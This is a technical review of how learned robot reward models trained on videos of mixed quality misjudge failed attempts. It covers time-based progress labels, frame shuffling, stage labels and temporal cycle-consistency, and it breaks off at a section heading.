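# Failure modes of reward models learned from videos of mixed quality

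## Rewards learned from video and the ways they can misjudge a failure

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a robot or software agent improves at a task through trial and error. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, and a reward function scores what happens, giving high scores for good behaviour and low scores for bad. After a batch of attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the agent tries again. The score is the algorithm's only evidence of what the designer wanted, so if a failed attempt scores highly, the algorithm can make that failure more frequent.

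A reward model is a reward function that a neural network has learned from data. For robots, it typically takes video frames, often with a written instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and returns a score for how well the task is going. Such models sometimes give high scores to failures. This can happen when some of the training videos show failed attempts and the training method treats them as good ones. It can also happen when a model trained almost entirely on videos of successes has to score a failure.

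### Reward, progress and return

The reward $r_t$ is the number for one moment $t$ of a trajectory, a trajectory being one recorded attempt. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write as

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

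Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later rewards less weight. Progress is a separate quantity, the share of the task completed at a given frame, from 0 to 1. It describes the state of the task, whether or not anyone uses it as a reward.

Suppose a camera records ten frames of a robot lifting a cup towards a shelf and dropping it. The true progress in these frames, using illustrative numbers, is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. The cup is at its highest in frame 7 and is lying on the table by frame 8. Without discounting, the return is 2.4 if the reward at each frame is the progress at that frame, but only 0.1 if the reward is the change in progress since the previous frame, because the loss from the drop cancels most of the earlier gain.

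The difference matters because, under the first scheme, a failure can get a higher return than a success even when every progress value is right. For example, an arm that holds the cup at 0.6 for thirty frames and never shelves it gets a return of 18, while an arm that takes the cup from 0.1 to 1.0 in ten even steps and then stops because the job is done gets 5.5.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods and found the word "reward" applied to models that return success probabilities, completion percentages, preferences between attempts, and expected returns. A correct estimate of expected return can look like an error. When the robot drops the cup, its progress has to fall, but its expected return may rightly stay high if it usually picks the cup up and tries again.

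### Why the reward comes from video

Engineers have long written rewards by hand, one task at a time. For placing a bowl on a plate, the survey by Liang and colleagues combines the distance to the target with a success condition, which is that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. This approach works only to the extent that engineers can measure what matters for the task. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that a program can compute the distance to an object from recorded positions, but judging cleanliness takes other evidence. If the formula leaves out a condition, the robot can violate it without lowering its reward. According to Lee and colleagues, hand-crafted rewards are also brittle and take extensive trial and error to tune, and the usual alternative is to have a person label every attempt.

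Videos of people and robots at work already contain much of the missing information. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) explains why a robot cannot simply copy them. A video usually shows how things looked without recording the actions. The demonstrator's embodiment (its body's shape, size and available actions) may also differ so much from the robot's that the actions of one have no counterpart in the other, as with a human wrist and a two-fingered gripper.

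In principle, a learned reward function avoids both difficulties because it scores what happens to the task and leaves the robot to find its own motions. But Mattson and colleagues note that earlier work found learned rewards entangled with the dynamics of the body in the demonstrations, so transfer to a new body needs to be tested.

### Mixed-quality collections and success-heavy datasets

Mixed-quality demonstrations are videos in which some attempts succeed, some succeed partly or clumsily, and some fail. Mattson and colleagues consider this the realistic case because people demonstrate tasks noisily, sometimes irrationally, and occasionally with hostile intent, so we can't assume that a video ends with the goal in view. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a reward model of the same name, lists exploration during reinforcement learning and small execution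 errors that compound as sources of robot failures. It calls suboptimal data ubiquitous in real-world robot learning.

Yet the large public robot datasets hold mostly successes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, trace this to how people use the data. The dominant way to train a robot policy is imitation, and a failed demonstration is the last thing one wants a policy to imitate, so curators filter it out. Failures are also costly to collect on purpose, since each takes time on a physical robot and may damage it. Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about one million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, is a case in point. When Lee and colleagues took episodes from it to train a reward model, every one was a demonstration, and so every one got the top grade. A model trained on those grades alone could reach perfect accuracy on them by returning the top grade every time. (They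 added artificial failures for this reason.)

The failures that do remain are hard to label. For a successful video, labels can simply rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, with elapsed time standing in for progress. In a failed attempt, progress may go up and down, so somebody has to annotate it frame by frame, which costs money, and annotators may disagree. Straight-line labels on the cup video would give the highest values to the frames in which the cup is lying on the table.

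### Kinds of failed trajectory

Failed attempts differ in what happened to the task, and a model that handles one kind may well miss another.

Some failed attempts never get the task started. In one recording by Lee and colleagues, a robot had to pull out a drawer, but its gripper failed to grasp the handle and fell away to the right, leaving the drawer closed. Such trajectories can still contain a lot of motion. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes robots that wipe with an empty gripper or press a switch without flipping it. In these cases the arm completes the whole routine without producing the required effect.

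Others stall, meaning progress stops changing for a while. In a simulated example from the same survey, a robot gets stuck on the second shoe and then fails.

An attempt can also end with the task partly done. Lee and colleagues asked for a toy monkey to be placed on top of a yellow towel, and one video ends with the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel. Partial completion is similar to stalling, but a stall is a stretch within a trajectory, while partial completion describes how the trajectory ends, so one attempt can show both.

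A setback is a loss of progress the robot has already made, whether it had finished the task or only part of it. In one real execution from Liang and colleagues, the robot was told to put the books back, but at 19.6 seconds it knocked the shelf over, which took true progress to zero. The dropped cup is also a setback. Setbacks are common, at least with current policies. In over half of the executions in RRM-Bench-1K, the survey's benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots, the state of the task got worse at least once. Most of these setbacks ended a failed attempt or followed a drop or a botched release. Robots less often undid something they had finished, as with the shelf.

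In other failures, the robot does the right thing to the wrong object or carries out a different task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that was supposed to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. The grasp and the pull can both be flawless, so the failure is clear only when the robot's actions are compared with the instruction.

Finally, an attempt may look finished and still be unsafe or careless. Tian and colleagues recorded a robot that had to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without touching a bowl, but the lid hit the bowl. In another video, a robot poured nuts from a cup onto a plate and some landed beside it. Only the first instruction explicitly ruled out the mistake. Avoiding spills is a standard that people bring to the task themselves.

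A single grade for the final state hides several of these distinctions. The rubric of Lee and colleagues runs from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) through 3 (good progress that violates major requirements) to 5 (every requirement met). The grade doesn't depend on how the robot reached that state. The closed drawer earns a 1, and the dropped cup would probably earn a 1 or a 2, although that robot came much closer to completing its task.

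Some failures cannot be identified from the video. In RRM-Bench-1K, more than a third of the single-camera views give only partial or insufficient evidence of whether the robot completed the task.

### Kinds of error in the model

The model's errors in judging an attempt are distinct from what went wrong in the attempt itself. They are easiest to study with the predicted reward curve, which plots the reward or progress that the model predicts for each frame against time. Here are three such curves for the cup, again with invented numbers.

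| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct curve (equal to true progress) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Wrong curve that keeps rising | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Wrong curve that stays level after the drop | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

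The three curves agree up to frame 7. On a video where the robot never drops the cup, they might agree to the end, so a model that looks accurate on successful demonstrations can still be useless for detecting a drop.

One of the two errors in the rising curve is a high score at the end of a failed attempt. Lee and colleagues found this error in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model (a large pretrained model that takes images or video together with text) that Google DeepMind trained on robotics data. For the drawer that stayed closed, the model returned a score of 5 out of 5. When prompted to describe the same video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box along. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of grasping and pulling from partial visual evidence.

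The other error is a predicted reward that rises through a setback. Liang and colleagues plotted the curves of nine models on the video of the toppled shelf. Five curves dropped when the shelf fell, but two ended higher than they had been before. Tian and colleagues saw the same upward drift when the robot was careless. All three models they tested predicted high rewards in the lid video, and two kept raising their predictions while the nuts spilled. The level curve in the table shows a milder form of this error. The reward doesn't change after the drop, so the robot keeps its credit for a lift that no longer counts.

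A reward model can give a high score before the task has succeeded. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 while the monkey was still held above the towel. In the cup example, a model would make the same mistake if it returned 0.95 at frame 7, when the cup was nearing the shelf, even if its score then fell correctly to 0.1. Checking only the last frame would miss the error.

These errors are all false positives, in which the model scores a failed attempt, or a failed moment in one, as success or progress. A ranking error instead involves two attempts. The model scores a failure above a success, and either score may be wrong. In one of the drawer studies by Luo and colleagues, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer attempt only about 37% of the time under Robometer, below the 50% expected by chance. The figure was about 81% against failures of every kind together,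 because most of the other failures made little progress, were easy to score low, and made up most of the average.

Kinds of failure do not correspond one-to-one with kinds of error. Opening the wrong drawer goes smoothly from start to finish, so it produces no dip in progress that a model could miss. Liang and colleagues found that general-purpose vision-language models detected losses of progress far better after a drop than after a placement at the wrong destination, where they barely beat their own base rate of predicting a fall in progress. A drop looks like a failure in any task, but a judge has to check the instruction to recognize that an object is in the wrong place.

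Reward models can also give a success a low score, which is a false negative. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that did pull the drawer open, and its description of the video ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. Within a trajectory, the equivalent error is predicting a drop in reward when the task has not got worse. Most of the specialised reward models that Liang and colleagues tested predicted drops more often than the task got worse. During training, a false positive can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while a false negative weakens the signal for the right one.

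## Elapsed time as a label for progress

To learn to predict progress, a model needs training videos with a number for every frame, and hardly anyone writes those numbers by hand. The commonest substitute is elapsed time. In a successful video of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

so the frame halfway through gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. The network then learns to predict these labels from the images and, usually, the instruction. A survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), lists studies going back to 2017 that learned rewards from temporal order and other structure in demonstrations. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, define the value of a frame in an expert's video as exactly $t/T$. The appeal is easy to see. Any successful video supplies its own labels for free, whatever the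 task or the robot.

### Three premises and how failures break them

Using elapsed time as a progress label assumes that the video ends with the task done, that progress never falls, and that the pace is roughly even. If each of the video's $T$ frames adds the same amount $c$, progress at frame $t$ is $ct$. Progress is 1 when the task is done, so $cT = 1$, which gives $c = 1/T$ and progress of $t/T$ at frame $t$.

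Using elapsed time as a label for progress assumes that progress never falls and that it rises at an even pace. The second assumption implies the first, but violating them causes different errors. If the robot speeds up and slows down without losing progress, the labels have the wrong values but still put the frames in the right order. If progress falls, the labels also put some frames in the wrong order.

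An attempt that ends partly done may break only the premise of success. If a robot lifts a cup steadily but runs out of time at a progress of 0.6, the labels rank the frames correctly but overstate its progress. In the extreme case, the robot never starts, so its pace is even but its progress stays at 0 while the labels rise to 1. A stall in the middle of a successful attempt breaks only the premise about pace. A setback breaks the premise that progress never falls, and if the robot doesn't recover, it also breaks the premise of success.

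When a robot opens the wrong drawer, all three premises behind time labels hold for the drawer it opened and fail only for the drawer named in the instruction. An attempt that reaches the goal carelessly can satisfy all three. Time labels don't record mistakes such as a spilled nut, so even a model that fit the labels perfectly wouldn't learn to penalise them.

Here is the label applied to the video of the dropped cup.

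| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time label $t/T$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The last frame is labeled 1.0, but true progress is 0.1. From frame 7 to frame 8, the label rises by 0.1 while true progress falls by 0.5. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that over any $H$ frames of a video, the label changes by $H/T$, whatever the robot did. Some training methods use such changes to decide which actions a policy should copy, so with time labels, the action that dropped the cup gets the same credit as the actions that lifted it.

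### Time labels on successful videos

Curators avoid the worst of this by labelling only successful episodes, but those contain setbacks too. Zhao and colleagues studied 150 episodes in which a two-armed robot flattened and folded clothes. If its grasp slipped, the robot could wrinkle a garment it had already smoothed. They corrected each time label by finding similar-looking frames in other episodes and averaging the labels of those frames. At 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell over the next 1.7 seconds or so. This is only an estimate of how often the robot lost progress, since nobody had measured true progress. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, which suggests that on this task elapsed time tracks the overall trend in progress but not the short-term changes.

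The correction helps little when an attempt fails outright. In Zhao and colleagues' configuration, it can change a label by at most 0.3, so the label on the last frame of the cup video could not fall below 0.7.

According to *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026), time labels are valid only if progress keeps rising and no scene recurs at a different time. Wiping a table violates the second condition, since a cloth in mid-stroke looks much the same on the second pass as on the tenth. When a progress monitor was trained on a mirrored sequence, where identical scenes had different labels, its predictions had no correlation with the labels. The predictions did at least depend on the scene, even though the monitor had the step number among its inputs and could have fitted the labels by counting.

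In successful videos, the task, the arm's motion and elapsed time all advance together, so a low training error doesn't show which of them the reward model relies on. Liang and colleagues found that, across 27 evaluators, frame-by-frame scores followed how far the execution had run more closely than they followed the state of the task. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Event2Reward* that adding failed videos doesn't fix this by itself, because normalised time keeps rising through stalls and setbacks.

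### Scoring shuffled frames

One way to avoid this problem is to estimate progress without training labels. Ma and colleagues' method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), does this by prompting a pretrained vision-language model (VLM). The prompt contains a task description and 30 frames sampled from the video, and the model outputs a completion percentage for each frame. It generates these estimates one at a time, each based on all the frames and its earlier estimates, which keeps them consistent.

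When Ma and colleagues supplied the frames in order, the model returned progress percentages that rose in a nearly straight line for every video, good or bad. They suspect that training on ordered videos taught the model to use chronology as a cue. GVL therefore shuffles every frame except the first. Many videos are physically plausible in reverse, so without the first frame as an anchor, the model could not distinguish a drawer opening from a drawer closing.

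Shuffling the cup video's frames hides their original order, which is the source of the time label's error. Frames 8 to 10 show a cup lying on the table, much as frame 1 does, so there is no obvious reason for a model without that order to give them a progress score near 1.

To test the method, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames, which runs from -1 to 1. A good model's VOC should be close to 1 on an expert video and lower on a clumsy or failed one, because repeated attempts and similar-looking frames are hard to put back in order. They then used VOC to detect success on six simulated two-armed tasks, counting an attempt as a success if its VOC exceeded 0.5. Each task had 1,000 attempts from a policy that succeeded about half the time. This method was right 71% of the time, or 75% with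 one example video in the prompt, while asking a VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded was right 62% of the time. Without shuffling, successes and failures had largely the same spread of VOC scores, so the method seems to depend on shuffling.

Still, at least a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Such a detector checks whether the frames can be put back in order, not whether the task succeeded, so it would go wrong on failed attempts whose frames are easy to order. Examples are a cup that rises smoothly to 0.6 and stops there, and the opening of the wrong drawer.

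A good attempt can also score badly if the camera is poorly placed. DROID, a large dataset of household manipulation, had an average VOC of -0.01. When Ma and colleagues inspected its low-scoring videos, they found many in which the camera missed the robot's motion or something blocked the view. They add that the metric may not suit repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring. Elapsed time is again the progress label whenever the prompt includes an expert video as an example, since that video's "ground-truth" progress is $t/T$.

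### Labels tied to stages

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with folding a T-shirt, where flattening the fabric may take a few motions or many. It reports that, when labels are based on elapsed time, a fully flattened shirt could get a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the video. A network trained on such different targets for the same picture can do little better than predict an average.

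Chen and colleagues had annotators mark where each stage of the task starts and ends. They then calculated $\bar\alpha_k$, the average share of a video's running time that stage $k$ takes up, and made that the stage's share of progress. If stage $k$ runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, a frame $t$ inside it gets

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k \, \frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

where $P_{k-1}$ is the combined share of all the earlier stages. Suppose that picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening it 50% and folding it 40%. A flattened shirt then gets 0.6 in every video, whether the robot needed a quarter of the running time to get there or nearly all of it.

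This corrects the premise about pace, but only between stages. Within a stage the label still rises in a straight line, so a slip halfway through the flattening doesn't lower it. To protect the other two premises, Chen and colleagues discarded every video that lacked the complete sequence of stages and excluded videos with serious mistakes, such as the arm hitting the table hard, from training. The model's only examples of falling progress were clips that they played backwards. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses a dataset of 3,156 episodes that has frame-level error labels as well as stages, so mistakes stay in the training data and labelled progress can fall.

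Chen and colleagues collected 36 shirt-folding rollouts from a real robot, split evenly between successes, partial successes and failures, and had each model sort them into these groups. Their model, which uses stage labels, sorted 35 correctly, including all 12 failures. ReWiND, a reward model that also trains on reversed clips but takes its labels from elapsed time, identified 7 of the 12 failures. GVL identified 5 of the failures and none of the successes, so it tended to score too low on this task.

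When Chen and colleagues left out the reversed clips, their model recognised only 9 of the 12 failures, so stage labels alone were not enough. Its error on held-out demonstrations was slightly lower without the clips (0.008 against 0.009), so anyone comparing the two models only on demonstrations would have chosen the worse one.

On a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, the lead over ReWiND shrank to 30 correct against 28, out of 36 rollouts. This is consistent with time labels doing the most harm where durations vary most, but so few rollouts are weak evidence. The test was also lenient because Chen and colleagues separated failures from partial successes at the median of each model's own average scores for the unsuccessful rollouts. A model could therefore inflate all of those scores and still sort the rollouts correctly, as long as no score crossed the threshold for success.

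### Three reward models against human scores

Tian and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with people's judgments as the ground truth. Their videos came from RoboArena, an evaluation network that Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up across seven academic institutions. An evaluator chooses a task, arranges the scene, runs several policies without knowing which is which, and scores each rollout from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues took 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each and sorted them into seven categories of increasing complexity: picking and placing (427 tasks), pushing and pulling (32), opening and closing (72), stacking (47), reorienting objects (68), pouring (30) and using tools (47).

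The three models represent different ways of getting a reward from video. Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND themselves on the expert demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment, with an objective that they write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t - \tfrac{t}{T}\big)^2 + \big(r_t^-\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward for a frame of a real demonstration, and $r_t^-$ is the prediction for an artificial negative, whose target is 0. For GVL, Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 as the VLM and explicitly prompted it to give low rewards when the robot did something undesired or unsafe. The third model, from *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), was trained on 35 million samples from real, simulated and human videos to predict the relative progress between two states. It also received more information than the other models, with three synchronised camera views and an image of the goal,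 taken from a successful rollout that they then removed from the test.

To rank the attempts at a task, Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over all the frames of a rollout. They then took every pair of rollouts with different human scores and checked whether the model's totals put the pair in the same order. If $P_c$ is the set of such pairs for task $c$, and $D_c$ is the fraction of them that the model gets wrong, the ordering accuracy is

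$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c| \, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

which is the share of all pairs in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5.

The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking and placing, in the low or middle 0.6s on reorienting and pouring, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on tool use, where the lowest score is barely better than chance. The overall decline looks real, but every category except picking and placing has only 30 to 72 tasks, so small differences between neighbouring categories may be noise.

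Ordering accuracy doesn't show whether a model scored the failure too high or the success too low. The direct evidence of over-rewarding is in the prediction curves for the lid that hit the bowl and for the spilled nuts. All three models' predictions kept rising in the lid video, which Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot rather than taking from RoboArena. Only ReWiND's and GVL's kept rising while the nuts spilled. Both videos were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

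### Summed rewards and trajectory length

Summing rewards over frames brings back the problem of the arm that holds the cup at 0.6 and never shelves it, because a long failure can outscore a short success even if every prediction is right. A success that advances evenly for $T$ frames and then stops gets a total of $(T+1)/2$, while a failure that stays at progress $q$ for $T'$ frames gets $qT'$. If the failure lasts three times as long as the success, it scores higher when $q$ exceeds roughly one sixth.

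RoboArena's protocol makes such differences in length likely. Atreya and colleagues had evaluators run each rollout until the robot completed the task or a fixed timeout expired, so failures will tend to be longer than successes. Tian and colleagues' formula does not divide by length. Sampling the same number of frames from every video, as Ma and colleagues did with 30, would remove much of the effect but not all, because a robot that quickly gets to 0.6 and never finishes still has a higher average progress than one that succeeds at a steady pace, which averages about 0.5.

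Some of the ordering errors may therefore come from the summing rather than the models. This may affect harder tasks more, if more of their attempts run until the timeout. Brief mistakes also barely change the sum, for example when a collision shows in one frame out of thirty and the model correctly gives that frame 0.

Atreya and colleagues asked human evaluators for a score proportional to the *maximum* progress reached, so the dropped cup would get 60 even though it ended up on the table. They also found that evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it was faster or more confident. Tian and colleagues' accuracy measure excludes pairs with equal scores, which probably removes many of the cases in which only the quality of execution differed. Repeating the ranking with each model's highest or final predicted progress would show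 how much the result depends on using the sum. These problems don't affect the lid and nut examples, because the error there is visible in the curve itself.

### Too few failures as an explanation

Tian and colleagues attribute the over-rewarding to the models having been shown too few real failures with human judgments attached. Their comparison of the three models can't establish this, because the models differ in architecture, training data and inputs. A further test supports the explanation better, because showing GVL videos of real failures improved its ordering of some tasks.

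They also consider whether cameras miss important information, such as force and touch, but argue that people judge these behaviours accurately without it. That argument is fair for force but weaker for vision, because RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and could presumably see more of the scene than the recorded views show.

The label is a second possible source of error in ReWiND. The model is trained to predict progress that rises to 1 by the last frame of every unedited training video. A failed video added to the unedited data would get the same rising targets as a successful one, so adding failures would help only if they were labeled differently.

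## Aligning videos with temporal cycle-consistency

Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) trains a network, without progress labels, to match the frames of one video to the frames of another by their place in the task. Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues introduced it in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019) for videos of everyday actions and sports, which pass through the same key moments at different speeds. For example, anyone pouring a drink touches the container before the liquid starts to flow, whatever the container looks like. The network turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers, and learns to give similar embeddings to frames from the same point in the action.

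Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) does not label frames with progress, so it cannot mislabel the frames of a failed video. But it assumes that the two videos it aligns have matching moments, and a failed video may lack some of them.

### Matching there and back

Take two videos of the same task with embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and $v_1, \dots, v_M$. TCC picks a frame $i$ of the first video and looks for its nearest neighbour in the second. A hard choice of one frame would give training no gradient to follow, so TCC uses a weighted average of all the frames, called the soft nearest neighbour:

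$$\tilde v = \sum_{j} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{-\|u_i - v_j\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|u_i - v_k\|^2}}$$

The weights add up to 1, and the closest frames get most of the weight. The same calculation then leads back from $\tilde v$ to the first video:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\|\tilde v - u_k\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|\tilde v - u_l\|^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_k k\,\beta_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the average frame number on return. If the match is good, the trip ends near the starting frame $i$, so the loss is the squared difference $(\mu - i)^2$. Training reduces this loss over many frames and video pairs.

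Suppose two four-frame videos show a robot putting a cup on a shelf, and the network gives each frame a single number. These are the weights for a cycle that starts at frame 2 of the first video.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First video, $u$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Second video, $v$ | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Weights $\alpha$ on the way out | 0.023 | 0.975 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Weights $\beta$ on the way back | 0.003 | 0.899 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

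The soft nearest neighbour is $\tilde v \approx 2.45$, the average return is $\mu \approx 2.10$, and the loss is about 0.01.

If the network gave every frame the same embedding, every trip would return to 2.5, the average frame number. The loss would be 2.25 for the first and last frames and 0.25 for the middle two, so this shortcut doesn't work. Other alignment objectives need extra protection against it. *Learning by Aligning Videos in Time* (2021) notes that minimising only the cost of aligning two videos can lead to trivial solutions, and adds a term that keeps distant frames of the same video apart.

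The squared difference has a weakness of its own. A return split evenly between frames 1 and 3 averages 2, so a trip from frame 2 would get a loss of zero without ever matching frame 2. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore preferred a version that also takes account of the variance $\sigma^2$ of the return:

$$\frac{(i-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \sigma$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise a spread-out return. On videos of pouring, this raised Kendall's tau from 0.61 to 0.85. Kendall's tau is a score from -1 to 1 for how far two rankings agree, in this case the order of the frames in one video and the order of their matches in the other.

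### XIRL's distance to the goal

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, turned TCC embeddings into a reward. They used the simpler squared difference, with frame numbers scaled to the length of the video. Their method, XIRL, first trains an encoder $\phi$ on successful videos of several embodiments and then freezes it. Next it averages the embeddings of the last frames of all $N$ videos to get the goal embedding:

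$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\text{last frame of video } i)$$

The reward for a state $s$ falls with its squared distance from that goal:

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s) - g\|^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ keeps the rewards in a range that suits reinforcement learning. Zakka and colleagues set it from the average distance between the first frames and the goal. The reward is 0 at the goal and negative elsewhere, so a robot that stalls collects more negative reward with every frame. Over attempts of equal length, this keeps a robot from earning a high total by waiting partway through the task.

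Their simulated benchmark, X-MAGICAL, illustrates why such a reward can carry over to a new body. In it, an agent sweeps three blocks into a target zone. The agent is a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep all three blocks together, while the gripper often moves one at a time, and its demonstrations are more than twice as long on average. Matching a frame from a stick's video to one in a gripper's video and back again returns to the starting frame only if the embeddings rely on something both videos show at the same stage of the task, such as the positions of the blocks, rather than the shape of the agent. The last frames of all the videos show the blocks in the zone, whichever agent put them there, so the average of those frames' embeddings can serve as a goal for an agent that appears in none of the videos.

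Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on three embodiments and used its reward to train a policy for the fourth. In all four combinations, policies learned better from XIRL's reward than from the other learned rewards tested. But the researchers had 1,000 demonstrations per agent and had discarded every attempt that might have failed.

An encoder trained this way can still give some failures low rewards, even though it trained on none. In a separate test, people used their hands and various tools to move pens into a mug and then into a glass. The XIRL reward ended low when the pens fell outside the glass, and at about half the value of a success when they stayed in the mug. Zakka and colleagues chose these videos as illustrations, so the results are weak evidence of how often XIRL scores failures correctly.

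### A finished frame with no counterpart

Adding failures to the training set can damage XIRL through both the encoder and the goal embedding. Mattson and colleagues explain that failures can harm the encoder because TCC, which trains it, relies on videos that start in similar states, end in success and share several key steps.

Suppose the second cup video now shows a robot that grips the cup but never lifts it, with embeddings 0, 2, 2 and 2. The last frame of the successful video has embedding 6, and its nearest neighbours in the failed video are at 2. A trip from that frame therefore returns to frame 2 instead of frame 4, and the loss is 4. Training could remove nearly all of this loss by moving the embedding of the failed video's last frame from 2 to 6, so that the trip returns to 3.98. But a cup still on the table would then have the same embedding as a cup on the shelf, and XIRL would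 give both the highest possible reward.

Mattson and colleagues trained XIRL's encoder on mixed-quality videos, and policies trained on the resulting reward failed almost completely. They had supplied known goal states instead of averaging the last frames, so a bad goal average cannot explain the failure. In one failed attempt they plotted, the predicted reward spiked. They think TCC likely gave the last frames of all the videos similar embeddings, so that failed endings looked like successes.

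### Whether TCC forces the endings together

The TCC loss doesn't require this in general. Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, and the frames of a successful video lie at (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0), while those of a failed video lie at (0, 10), (2, 10), (4, 10) and (6, 10). Every squared distance between the two videos is 100 larger than it would be if their embeddings coincided. Every exponential therefore shrinks by the same factor, $e^{-100}$, which cancels when the weights are normalised. The loss is the same in both cases, but here the failed ending is 10 away from the successful one and would get a very low reward.

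The loss also doesn't depend on which frames form the pairs. If the failed video's embeddings ran backwards, with its first frame matched to the successful video's last, the loss would be just as low. *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021) criticises earlier cycle-consistency training for checking each match separately and ignoring the overall order. *HOST* (2026), a robot-learning method, combines TCC with a search for a matching path that never goes back in time.

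In practice, though, successful and failed attempts often start from similar scenes. XIRL's encoder processes one image at a time, so it gives similar first frames similar embeddings, and the two videos then can't start 10 apart. Suppose the failed video follows the successful one and diverges from it only at the end, with embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, $d$). The successful video's last frame, at (6, 0), is a distance $d$ from the failed video's last frame and 2 from its third. It matches the failed video's last frame only if $d$ is less than 2.

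The goal is at (6, 0), and setting $\kappa = 36$ gives the starting frame a reward of -1. A failed ending within 2 units of the goal then gets at least -0.11, whereas it would have got -0.44 if its embedding had stayed at (2, 0). So when the videos share a beginning, keeping the loss low can bring their endings close together.

Bad matches can produce the largest loss at the ends of a video, as the example with identical embeddings showed, and this could add to the pressure. Failures could also add to it because they affect most comparisons once they are common. If a quarter of the videos succeed and training draws pairs at random, only about 6% of pairs contain two successes, while 56% contain two failures.

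Still, the encoder can only use what is visible in each image. If the robot never moves, the last frame looks like the first, so a single-image encoder cannot place one at the start and the other at the goal. A failed ending can get a successful embedding only if it has something in common with a successful ending, such as the arm's final position. When two failed videos show an arm moving and a cup staying still, their frames differ mainly in the arm's position, so training on many such pairs could teach the encoder to track the arm instead of the cup. The worst false positives would then be attempts in which the arm completes its routine without moving the object.

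TCC thus allows failed and successful endings to merge and encourages it under common conditions. One reward curve isn't enough to show that this merging caused Mattson and colleagues' encoder to fail. A more direct test would train one encoder with failures and another without, then compare how far apart each places the two kinds of ending.

### Failures in the goal embedding

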